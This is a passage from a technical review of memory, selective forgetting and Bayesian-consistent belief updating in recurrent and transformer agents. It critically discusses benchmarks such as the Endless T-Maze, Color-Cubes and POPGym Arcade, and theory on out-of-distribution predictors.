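In Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent, the bottleneck is an output of the recurrent layer, and the next update starts from the recurrent layer's 256 units rather than from the bottleneck. In Tiger with 80 per cent sounds, the state error for the map from belief to network was 2.9 at the bottleneck and 28.3 in the recurrent layer. In the two-armed bandit, it was 0.8 at the bottleneck and 21.4 in the recurrent layer, compared with 11.4 in the recurrent layer of the reward-only agent. The predictive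 agent thus computes a compact and fairly accurate belief at each step, but from a larger state that also retains other information about the history.

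## Whether trained networks remember and forget selectively

Old information in a network's state is harmless as long as the readout can ignore it, but it becomes a problem when it contradicts new information or uses capacity needed for more useful information. How much of the past an agent should keep depends on how fast the world changes.

### Why old information loses value

Suppose a fact is either "left" or "right" and flips with probability 0.1 at every step. An agent sees a perfect cue once and has to name the current value $k$ steps later. The cue is still correct if the fact has flipped an even number of times, which has probability

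$$P_k = \frac{1 + 0.8^k}{2}.$$

An answer based on the cue is correct 90 per cent of the time after one step, 66 per cent after five and about 55 per cent after ten. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, the average score after $k$ steps is $0.8^k$, which falls by a fifth at every step. After ten steps the cue provides about 0.008 bits of information about the fact but still takes a whole bit to store, so an agent with room for one bit would do better to use it for almost anything else.

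An agent with plenty of memory can keep the cue but needs to give it less weight, as in the task where the tiger changes doors.

With perfect cues, a single LSTM memory cell can do this exactly. The cell stores $+1$ for a left cue and $-1$ for a right one. If the forget gate is 0.8 between cues, the cell's value $k$ steps after a cue is $\pm 0.8^k$, which equals $2b - 1$, where $b$ is the correct belief in "left". A forget gate of 0 when a new cue arrives lets that cue overwrite the old value, and a forget gate of 1 preserves a permanent fact. The gates only have to detect whether a cue is present.

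Re-ranking, which means changing which of several stored items matters most, is harder. Suppose an agent remembers where a red cube and a blue cube are, and is on its way to the red one when its instructions change to blue. It has learned nothing new about the blue cube's position, so it can succeed only if it kept that position in memory while heading for the red one. Once a forget gate has erased an item, changing the gate cannot restore it. The agent therefore has to store the items separately, keep each one according to how likely it is to be needed later, and use the current instruction to select which one to read out.

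### Overwriting in the Endless T-Maze

Most memory benchmarks for reinforcement learning test retention alone. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues built the Endless T-Maze to test overwriting (*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right at the end into the next one. A cue at the start of each corridor shows the correct turn and then disappears, so only the latest cue matters. The agent earns 1 point for a correct turn, and loses 1 point for a wrong turn and 0.01 for every other step.

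They compared an LSTM agent with four others. GTrXL is a transformer that looks up stored activations from earlier steps. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps a set of traces that fade exponentially, and Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) keeps a matrix whose entries the network strengthens or weakens at each step. The last agent had no memory. All five trained for 2 million steps with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The table gives the share of episodes that each agent completed successfully, with corridors of exactly ten steps or of a random length from one to ten:

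| Corridors | Length | LSTM | GTrXL | SHM | FFM | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 1 | random | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 3 | random | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | random | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
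| 10 | random | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With ten corridors of random length, the LSTM succeeded every time, while the transformer and both structured memories scored about zero. So a recurrent network can learn from reward alone to act on the newest cue, at any delay within the range tested.

The LSTM's two low scores, 0.69 and 0.83, probably reflect failed training runs, since both come from fixed lengths, which ought to be easier. Shchendrigin and colleagues report standard errors of 0.31 and 0.17 over ten runs, but ten success rates with these averages can't have standard errors above about 0.15 and 0.13. The figures would fit three runs per setting, with two perfect and the third succeeding in 7 per cent of episodes for the lower score and 49 per cent for the higher.

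FFM's results show why random corridor lengths make the task harder. When the lengths are fixed, a memory that fades at a constant rate can solve the task without a gate. If each cue's trace halves over a ten-step corridor, the newest cue always outweighs all the earlier ones combined. With random lengths, several one-step corridors can follow one another, and at this rate two old cues can outweigh the newest. Preventing this would require the trace to halve at every step, which would leave a cue with 0.1 per cent of its strength after ten steps. This may be part of the reason FFM was perfect in seven of the eight fixed-length settings and never scored above 0.43 with more than one corridor of random length. It can't be the whole reason, because an agent that reached every junction and guessed would complete three corridors 12.5 per cent of the time, and FFM scored zero with three corridors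 of up to ten steps.

The transformer's failure is weak evidence about overwriting, because it did no better than guessing even with a single corridor, where there is nothing to overwrite. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that GTrXL is unstable when reward is sparse, noting that it succeeded every time on an easy task with frequent rewards and penalties. Another paper provides evidence that attention itself isn't the obstacle. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a full-history transformer with a different algorithm, and it solved a T-Maze with one cue and a 128-square corridor every time.

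The training settings weren't equal either. PPO can include an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for keeping its actions unpredictable. The LSTM's bonus was at least 100 times as large as the others', and the agents ran on three different software frameworks. Tuning each agent separately is reasonable, but it means the table ranks whole training set-ups, of which the memory design is only one part.

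### What the gates contribute

To find out whether the LSTM's gates explain its success, Shchendrigin and colleagues replaced it with a GRU and with a plain recurrent network. They tested each on mazes whose corridors differed in number or length from those in training. The plain network succeeded in only a few combinations. The GRU handled different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, different lengths. The LSTM handled changes in length best. Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that gates have a key influence on overwriting and that the LSTM's advantage over the GRU shows the importance of adaptive forgetting.

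The comparison is better evidence for gates in general than for that explanation. Gates also help the learning signal persist over a long delay, so the plain network might have failed because it never learned to store the cue. A GRU's gate also adapts to the input, so adaptive forgetting doesn't distinguish it from an LSTM. A more direct test would hold an LSTM's forget gate constant and change nothing else.

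Success in this maze also doesn't show that the LSTM erased anything. Ten binary cues take up only ten bits, and the network had 128 units, so it could have kept every cue and read out the latest. The study didn't test whether old cues could still be decoded from the network's state.

### Re-ranking in Color-Cubes

The second environment in the 2026 study, Color-Cubes, was meant to test re-ranking. The agent moves on a grid of 25 squares with three coloured cubes and has to reach the cube of a given colour. An episode has three phases, each with a new target. The agent sees the cubes' colours and positions at the start of a phase and must then rely on memory. At each step, one of the non-target cubes teleports with probability 0.3. At the medium level, the agent then sees all the new positions and colours. At the extreme level, it sees only the positions, so it has to work out which cube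 moved by checking which old position is now empty. The trivial level has one cube and one phase.

All five agents scored zero at both the medium and the extreme level. At the trivial level, GTrXL, SHM and FFM succeeded every time and the LSTM only 52 per cent of the time, which reverses the order from the T-Maze. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that these memory mechanisms may be unable to handle tasks that require more than forgetting information.

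That reading goes further than the results allow. When every agent scores zero, the test can't distinguish a failure of memory from a failure to explore or navigate, and an agent that had trouble finding one cube would be unlikely to find three in a row. Memory size can't have been the limit, because the positions of three cubes amount to less than 14 bits. The medium level may not require re-ranking. According to the description of the environment, the agent sees every colour and position afresh when a phase begins, and the current target never teleports, so an agent could succeed by storing a single position and overwriting it in each phase. The extreme level seems to require more, but no agent got far enough for its score to be informative.

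A smaller test of the same ability had a better outcome. In *ALER*, follow-up work from October, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) sort observations by how they affect the correct answer. An observation calls for retention if it leaves the answer unchanged, for rewriting if it sets an answer that doesn't depend on the old one, and for fusion if it transforms the old answer. In their Rune T-Maze, the agent sees a cue and then walks over runes. An "Invert" rune makes the opposite turn correct, and a "ResetRules" rune makes the original cue correct again.

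When both runes can appear, the agent needs at least four memory states, one for each combination of original cue and currently correct turn. An agent that replaced the cue with its inverse could not recover the original cue after a reset. The original cue can therefore become irrelevant and then relevant again, which is a minimal case of re-ranking.

Their agent, ALER, adds ten memory slots to an LSTM. At each step the network computes write weights $w_i$ that add up to one, and each slot $m_i$ moves towards the new content $x$:

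$$m_i \leftarrow (1 - w_i)\,m_i + w_i\,x.$$

Because the weights always sum to one, the agent writes something at every step, and a stored cue survives only if the agent directs later writes to other slots. Trained on reward, ALER succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on all five combinations of runes, including the one with resets. It also scored at least 0.82 in all sixteen Endless T-Maze settings. The accuracy of decoding a new cue from the slots was 0.52 before a single write and 0.99 after it. So an agent trained on reward can learn to keep a fact that has no immediate use, at least when there are very few facts and the architecture has separate slots for them.

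### How much old screens influence decisions

A version of Color-Cubes with everything in view would have shown how much of the failure was due to memory. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, make this kind of comparison possible. Their benchmark, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, contains ten simple video games, each in a fully visible version and a partly hidden one. Both versions have the same rules, actions and screen format. This allows two measurements:

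- The *observability gap* is an agent's return on the visible version minus its return on the hidden one. A small gap means that its memory makes up for most of what it can't see.
- The *memory bias* is the return on the visible version with a memory minus the return without one. It measures what the memory adds or takes away when there is nothing to remember.

They trained seven kinds of memory with five random starts each. The average bias was negative for all seven, so having a memory lowered the return when the agent didn't need one. Models with quite different memories can earn almost the same return. On the hidden games, a Gated Delta Net earned 0.469 and a linearised GRU earned 0.471. The Gated Delta Net's gap was 0.090 smaller, but its bias was 0.091 worse. It apparently recovered more of the hidden information, but some other difficulty, probably in training, cancelled the advantage.

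The visible games also provide a clean test of selection, because the current screen contains everything relevant and the ideal influence of every earlier screen is zero. To measure the actual influence of the screen at time $t$ on the estimated action values at time $n$, they calculated

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \big\| \partial Q_n(a)/\partial o_t \big\|_1}{\sum_{i \le n} \sum_a \big\| \partial Q_n(a)/\partial o_i \big\|_1},$$

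which is the sensitivity to that screen as a share of the sensitivity to all screens so far. In every game and with every memory model, a significant share went to screens from the first two thirds of the episode. They call this "value smearing". It occurred even though the agents had a direct connection around the memory and could have ignored it, and it also appeared with two other training algorithms.

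This seems to conflict with Lambrechts and colleagues' finding that information about irrelevant variables fell during training. Those variables were unrelated to the task, though, whereas an old screen of a balancing pole is related to the current one, so an estimate that depends partly on old screens will usually be nearly right. One of the models, a linear recurrent unit, scored 0.99 out of 1 on the easiest visible pole-balancing game despite the smearing, so it could gain almost no extra reward by ceasing to use old screens.

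Even a large share of the sensitivity could be too small to affect decisions, so Wang and colleagues also checked whether old screens could change what the agent did. They added noise to a single past screen and found that the agent's preferred action could still change 50 or even 100 steps later. Shuffling the first few screens of an episode, without noise, had similar effects. The influence is thus large enough to matter when something unusual happens. Wang and colleagues suggest that smearing may explain part of the negative memory bias, but acknowledge that they haven't shown this.

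### Too much room to learn forgetting

A network with spare capacity may be expected to keep too much. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in language models, which learn from prediction. Mamba-2 multiplies its old state by an input-dependent retention factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before adding new content. The models were trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All but the smallest could almost always retrieve a five-digit number from a text of that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens, the models' accuracy was poor or zero, even when the number had appeared recently.

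The models were able to forget but had not learned to do so. In one layer, three of the eight components that Chen and colleagues examined still held more than 99.7 per cent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. Old content piled up until it interfered with new content. Multiplying every $\alpha_t$ by 0.9999 and weakening new writes by a quarter reduced the damage without retraining, although it made the models somewhat worse on short texts. Over 32,000 steps, a factor of 0.9999 leaves only 4 per cent of a token's contribution.

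Two further results go against the expectation that flexibility and thorough training produce selective memory. When Chen and colleagues trained a model from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens, it could forget at first but gradually lost this ability, while its recall within 512 tokens improved. They also found that the training length a model needed to learn to forget grew in proportion to the size of its state. They conclude that a network learns to forget only when the training sequences contain more than its state can hold.

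This is consistent with the theory about the optimum, which doesn't require a compact memory. But it means that selective memory comes from pressure on memory, which is weaker in a more flexible network.

### A summary of fixed size

Limiting what the agent carries forward could create that pressure. The agent in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, an October 2026 preprint, is a transformer with a buffer for the latest 32 steps and a summary of four vectors with 256 numbers each. When the buffer is full, the network replaces the summary with a new one computed from the old summary and the buffer, then empties the buffer. Information older than the buffer therefore lasts only if every rewrite preserves it. No loss specifies what the summary should contain. Training backpropagates the errors in later values and actions through all the rewrites.

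Wang and colleagues (led by Jiawen Wang, whereas Zekang Wang and Zhe He led the POPGym Arcade study) trained it on tasks of up to 500 steps and then let it run for 4,000 with its weights fixed. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, so it should reuse their positions once it has found them. In another, it has to reach three goals in a maze with scrambled controls. The table gives the doors or goals reached per 500 steps late in the run. In the "new" columns, the room changed every 500 steps or the maze every 1,000, while the controls stayed the same:

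| Memory | Same room | New rooms | Same maze | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, overwritten | 46.0 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Summary, added to | 45.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Buffer only | 2.9 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| GRU | 40.6 | 1.6 | 19.1 | 16.1 |
| Full history | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The agent used its summary. When the researchers replaced it with the summary from a different room, the agent's next search went to that room's key far more often. Clearing the summary at every rewrite removed its benefit on all the tasks they tested.

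The second row is the most informative about forgetting. In that version, the network adds each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it, so it can remove old content only by writing its negative. This worked in training, where each task involved about 15 rewrites, but a 4,000-step run involves more than 120. In the repeated maze, the summary drifted in one direction and grew to tens of times the size of the summary in the overwriting version, and the agent reached fewer and fewer goals. When the researchers wiped the memory at every new attempt, the agent kept reaching about 21 goals per 500 steps, so the carried-over memory caused the decline.

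The full-history agent's poor results are weaker evidence that forgetting helps, because the agent had never trained on histories longer than 500 steps, and its performance in the maze declined even when the researchers wiped its memory at each attempt.

When the room changed, the agent with the overwritten summary found a door in only 34 per cent of the new rooms. The agent with only a buffer found one in 72 per cent, although it couldn't remember where the door was for the next attempt. The outdated summary most likely misdirected the search. Every training task had kept the same room throughout, so an agent never gained by giving up a known key position. In the Endless T-Maze, by contrast, each episode with several corridors rewarded replacing the old cue, and the LSTM learned to do so.

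After 4,000 steps, the summary and buffer together took about 1 per cent of the storage a full history would need, but the summary still had more capacity than the task required. The positions of a key and a door in a room of 64 squares take 12 bits, and a single vector has 256 numbers. Agents with one vector did about as well as those with four, eight or sixteen. The theory of optimal decisions with too little memory hardly applies with this much spare capacity.

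It is also unclear how much of the selection came from training. In a card-counting task, the agent answered 98.9 per cent of the questions correctly with its summary and 68.0 per cent with only the buffer. Wang and colleagues then cut the training signal at every rewrite of the summary, so that later errors could not influence what it kept. Accuracy was still 91.4 per cent, so about three quarters of the summary's benefit did not depend on learning what to keep. Similarly, frozen recurrent networks could hold a single bit well.

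### Selection in proportion to value

Reward can train a recurrent network to remember a cue through a delay and to act on a newer cue instead when one arrives, provided that training includes such replacements. Reward has also produced re-ranking in ALER, but only for two bits and with slots built for the purpose. None of these studies demonstrates re-ranking for a larger set of facts, and Color-Cubes was so hard for the agents that its results don't settle the question. Networks don't seem to need to erase information that no longer matters unless keeping it lowers the reward during training.

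The expectation that a network keeps information in proportion to its value goes further than any of these results. Testing it would require several facts of different value and too little memory to hold them all, and none of these experiments had both. A test could build on the ageing cue by showing an agent cues about several facts, some of which flip with probability 0.1 per step and others with 0.01. After ten steps, a cue correctly predicts a fact of the first kind 55 per cent of the time and one of the second kind 91 per cent. With enough noise in the state to make memory scarce, a selective network should give most of its memory to the slow facts, and a decoder could check whether it does.

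## Whether updates stay rational outside the training tasks

An agent can do badly on a new task while updating perfectly. Suppose a network learns to predict coins whose biases the experimenter always draws evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and then meets a coin that lands heads 20 times in 20 tosses. When biases ranged evenly from 0 to 1, the correct prediction after such a run was 0.955. For the narrow range it is

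$$\frac{\int_{0.4}^{0.6}\beta^{21}\,d\beta}{\int_{0.4}^{0.6}\beta^{20}\,d\beta} \approx 0.573.$$

The prediction never exceeds 0.6, however long the run of heads, because training included no coin more biased than that. If the new coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the predictor's loss is eventually about 0.23 nats per toss higher than that of a predictor that knows the bias, and more tosses don't reduce the gap. The gap arises because the predictor's prior doesn't fit the coin, even though its reasoning contains no mistake.

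Now suppose another network gives heads a probability of 0.573 after 20 heads and 0.52 after 21. If the coin's bias is fixed, no prior could produce this drop, because one more head always makes the coins that favour heads more probable. This network is therefore no longer updating rationally for such a coin.

Both networks would score badly on the new coin. Knowing the training tasks would be enough to predict the first network's answers but not the second's, because the second updates inconsistently.

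### What training leaves undetermined

Errors on rare histories barely raise the training loss. Only about one in 190,000 narrow-coin episodes begins with twenty heads in a row, so a network could predict 0.955 instead of 0.573 after those twenty heads and still have almost the lowest possible loss.

Training on reward leaves similar gaps. The best Tiger agent for a single round opens a door as soon as its count reaches 3, so it never hears a sound that would take the count to 4. Suppose an experimenter jams the doors until one more sound takes the count to 4. One agent might then open the favoured door, while another, whose state happens to reset at 4, might start listening again. Both earned the same reward in training. Their responses to the extra sound depend on their architecture, initial weights and early exploration.

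*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much prediction error a small training error can hide. For example, a task might always produce the same sequence of zeros and ones, with an opening that has a probability of one in a million across all the training tasks. Suppose a predictor is exactly Bayesian except that, after this opening, it assigns each symbol a probability of one half for the next 1,000 steps. Its expected training loss would be at most 0.001 bits above the minimum, but its total squared error in that task over those steps would be 500. An exact Bayesian predictor that gave the task a prior weight of one in a million would have a total squared error of at most 13.8, however long the sequence.

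Averaged over the training tasks, the extra squared error is no more than about 0.7 times the excess training loss, so a benchmark with the same mix of tasks would hardly register the problem. Li and Teng also bound what happens when the mix changes. Let $\eta$ be the excess training loss, and suppose that no task is more than $C$ times as common in the new mix as in training. Compared with a Bayesian that has the right prior for the new mix, the trained predictor's extra error is at most of the order of

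$$\log C + C\eta.$$

The first term remains even for a perfectly trained network, because its prior is outdated. The second comes from imperfect training, and a change of tasks can multiply it. If a network trained on the narrow range is tested on a coin with a bias of 0.9, $C$ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The result describes the worst case, and Li and Teng report no experiments on how often trained networks come close to it.

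### Testing for consistency without knowing the prior

One can check a network for inconsistent updating without knowing what prior it has learned. Tosses of a coin with a fixed bias are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the network's prediction after heads-heads-tails should equal its prediction after tails-heads-heads.

Another check compares a prediction with its own expected future value. Let $p$ be the network's probability of heads now, $p_h$ its probability after seeing one more head, and $p_t$ its probability after one more tail. Then a consistent predictor of a fixed coin satisfies

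$$p\,p_h + (1-p)\,p_t = p.$$

If the average on the left were higher than $p$, the estimate would be expected to rise later, so it should already be higher. A quantity whose expected next value, given what has been observed so far, equals its current value is called a martingale. Under Laplace's rule, the predicted probability of heads after one head is 2/3, and it will move to 3/4 after another head or 1/2 after a tail. The average is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac23$, which equals the current prediction.

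A predictor can pass either check and fail the other. One that always moves 30 per cent of the way towards the latest toss satisfies the equation exactly, but its predictions depend on the order of the tosses. Starting from 0.5, it predicts 0.455 after heads-tails and 0.545 after tails-heads. Another might predict 0.9 whenever heads are ahead, 0.1 whenever tails are ahead and 0.5 when they are level. Its predictions don't depend on order, but they fail the equation because, when heads are ahead by one, it predicts 0.9 and its expected next prediction is 0.86.

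Passing both checks after every history is a strong result. The equation rearranges to $p(1-p_h) = (1-p)p_t$, so the predictor gives heads-tails and tails-heads the same probability. If order doesn't affect later predictions either, every reordering of a sequence gets the same probability. For endless sequences, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti then implies that the predictions are those of a Bayesian with some prior over biases. That prior may be a poor one, since the ideal predictor for the narrow coins also passes both checks.

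Order independence and the martingale property both need care when the world changes. If the tiger moves, the order of observations is informative, and a good agent should respond to it. The martingale property still holds for beliefs about a question with a fixed answer, such as where the tiger will be at step 50, but not for beliefs about where it is now.

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested exchangeability on combinations of evidence withheld from training. Their models are transformers with 4,051 parameters, not recurrent networks. The models read groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol gives the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two give the values of its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group's context, and each of the three contexts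 has its own symbols. In one context, the models were never trained to predict the cause after both effects had appeared, so they had to learn from the other two contexts how to combine the effects.

Across 45 trained models, exchangeability held to within the models' ordinary prediction error. In the cases withheld from training, the belief about the cause pointed in the right direction but was too weak. The log-odds were correct after one effect and should have doubled after two that agreed, but they fell short of that.

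A shortfall like this also violates the martingale property. Take effects that match the cause with probability 0.8. After one plus, the belief in a plus cause is 0.8, and after a second it should be 0.941. If the log-odds rose by only half as much as they should, the belief would be 0.889. The other effect agrees 68 per cent of the time, and when it disagrees the belief returns to 0.5, so the expected next belief would be 0.76 instead of 0.8. (The size of the shortfall here is only for illustration.)

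Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to how these models combine evidence. Attention roughly averages the two effects, so two that agree give about the same signal as one. The final normalisation layer then strengthens the signal by rescaling the activations, but in the withheld context it didn't strengthen it enough. When the researchers shifted the internal belief directly, the predictions for the cause and for the remaining effect moved together as Bayes' rule requires. A recurrent network would have to accumulate the evidence in its state, so it needn't have the same weakness. The results may also overstate the models' performance somewhat, because the researchers kept the version from each run that came closest to the Bayesian answers on sequences outside the training data.

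Mohammadpour and Franke cite a 2024 paper by Falck, Wang and Holmes for the martingale property. The paper uses this property to examine whether large language models learn from their context as Bayesians.

### LSTMs with the wrong expectations

When researchers know the training prior, they can also compare a network on new tasks with an exact Bayesian that still uses that prior. Genewein and colleagues did this in 2023 with their coins that change bias at hidden times. In one of their training distributions, a change comes halfway through the sequence with probability one half, then halfway through each half with probability one half, and so on. A network trained on sequences of 256 tosses should therefore come to expect a change at toss 128. For the test, they drew the length of each stretch between changes uniformly from 1 to 256, so changes could come anywhere.

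Networks trained on the halving distribution did slightly better on the new sequences than the exact predictor for that distribution. Among the better networks, those that fitted the training distribution more closely tended to be less robust. One would expect this if optimisation moves a network towards the Bayesian answer for its training tasks, including that answer's errors on other tasks. Networks trained on a second distribution of changes had nearly the same total error on the new sequences as the corresponding exact predictor, for every architecture tested.

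These results point to a wrong prior rather than inconsistent updating, but not decisively. Genewein and colleagues compared total errors averaged over 10,000 sequences, and two predictors can have the same average error while disagreeing on individual histories. Kuo and colleagues' test of transfer between tiger games with different sounds has the same limitation, because it measured only return.

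Longer sequences combine the two problems. The researchers trained the networks on 256 tosses and tested them on up to 4,096. Every network got worse compared with the exact predictor, though LSTMs held up best and no recurrent network broke down completely. But under the halving distribution, when a change is likely depends on the sequence's length, so a network trained on 256 tosses also had the wrong prior for 4,096. The LSTMs that coped with unfamiliar corridor lengths in the Endless T-Maze didn't have that problem.

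### Training on every kind of sequence

If the trouble is a narrow prior, one remedy is to train the network on as wide a range of sequences as possible. In theory the ideal is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers every computer program that could have produced the sequence. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs count most. For a source whose shortest program has 100 bits, the total squared error over an endless sequence is at most about 69. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, but it is easy to generate training data by running random programs and recording their output. Training on that data with log loss then pushes the network towards the Bayesian prediction, as it did for the coins.

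Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* with recurrent networks and transformers of several sizes. They limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. For comparison, they also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, and on random sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for these random sources, and the largest LSTMs and transformers nearly matched it. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed.

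The networks trained on random programs transferred modestly to the other data. Transformers gained a little accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the random sources. The baseline was easy to beat, because it guessed evenly among the symbols. So the networks had learned some patterns that are useful elsewhere, but they were far from universal predictors. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have the universality of the ideal predictor.

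Later theory explains why such a guarantee is hard to get. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable source, so none is strictly outside the training distribution, but the weights fall very fast. Li and Teng show that the error from imperfect training can grow in proportion to $\eta\,2^{K}$, where $K$ is the length of the source's shortest program. For a program of only 30 bits, $2^{K}$ is about a billion. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, also from 2026, cites a more pessimistic conclusion by Tom Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties.

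Li and Teng's bound also suggests a practical compromise, which is to draw a fixed share of the training data from a family of tasks that matters. The guarantee for that family then depends on the share and not on how rare the tasks would otherwise be. This helps only when someone knows in advance which tasks will matter.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A predictor can also leave its training distribution by starting to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the recordings don't include what the expert knew.

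The model can predict the expert perfectly. It assigns each box a probability of one half and, once the expert has chosen, correctly predicts that the chosen box contains the prize. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random. It then updates as though the expert had made the choice and assigns probability one to finding the prize, although the true probability is still one half.

Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ its outcome. The correct update after watching the expert and the correct update after choosing an action oneself are

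$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ accounts for the evidence that the expert's choice gives about $\theta$. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention, meaning that the agent took it without knowing $\theta$, so only its outcome is evidence about $\theta$.

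A model that mistakes its own actions for expert advice can become more confident in a choice after it fails. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed slot machine whose best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and whose other arms pay 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each other arm 10 per cent. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08, but if it also counts its own pull as expert advice, the belief rises to 0.33. With this mistake, the agent settled on a wrong arm in two of three simulated runs of 20 pulls. With the correct update, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. The simulations used the probabilities directly rather than a trained network, so they illustrate the error but don't measure how often networks make it.

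A training method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching fixes the problem. The learner chooses an action and updates its memory on that action. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the loss depends on the probability that the learner had given to the expert's action. Because the learner trains on histories of its own actions, it learns that those actions are not evidence about the hidden facts. An agent trained on reward from its own experience also avoids the problem, because it too chose its actions without access to the hidden facts.

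Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond during training. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when only recordings of the expert are available. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) proposes learning the structure of a task from recordings first, then removing the delusion with further online training, which should need much less data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the error as one of the effects of hidden causes in imitation. In its example, a learner that sees a car's dashboard learns to brake whenever the brake light is on, although a hazard on the road caused both the light and the braking. The problem is smaller when observations reveal the hidden fact quickly, because the agent then has little left to infer from its actions.

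### Updating too little and too much on familiar tasks

Recurrent networks can update poorly even on the tasks they were trained on, so poor updating on a new task doesn't show that the novelty caused it. Kumar, Manoogian and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Neurocomputational Underpinnings of Suboptimal Beliefs in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using plain recurrent networks trained on a game from schizophrenia research. In the game, a hidden helicopter drops bags that land scattered around its position, and the agent moves a bucket to catch the next one.

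The game has two conditions, and an input tells the agent which one applies. In the change-point condition, the helicopter jumps to a random place with probability 0.125 on each trial, so a bag that lands far away is a sign that the helicopter has moved, and the agent should follow it. In the oddball condition, the helicopter only drifts, but each bag has the same probability of landing at a random place, so the agent should ignore a distant bag.

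Agents trained with a discount factor of 0.95 behaved roughly this way. Those trained with a factor of 0.5 moved the bucket too little after real changes and too much after outliers. A weaker learning signal, shorter stretches of experience between weight updates, and random noise in the network's state also reduced the difference between the two responses. Kumar and colleagues trained 50 networks for each setting, so the pattern doesn't come from a few unlucky runs.

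However, the bucket's movements don't directly reveal what the agent believes. The discount factor is part of the agent's goal, so changing it can change the best action even if the belief stays the same. The bucket moves 10 units per step, and after a jump the helicopter is on average about 100 units away. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward ten steps later keeps 60 per cent of its value, but with 0.5 it keeps only 0.1 per cent. An agent with the lower factor has little reason to make the trip even if it knows exactly where the helicopter went. A low discount factor could therefore explain some of the under-updating, but not the excessive response to outliers, because moving the bucket after an outlier takes extra steps and makes the next catch less likely.
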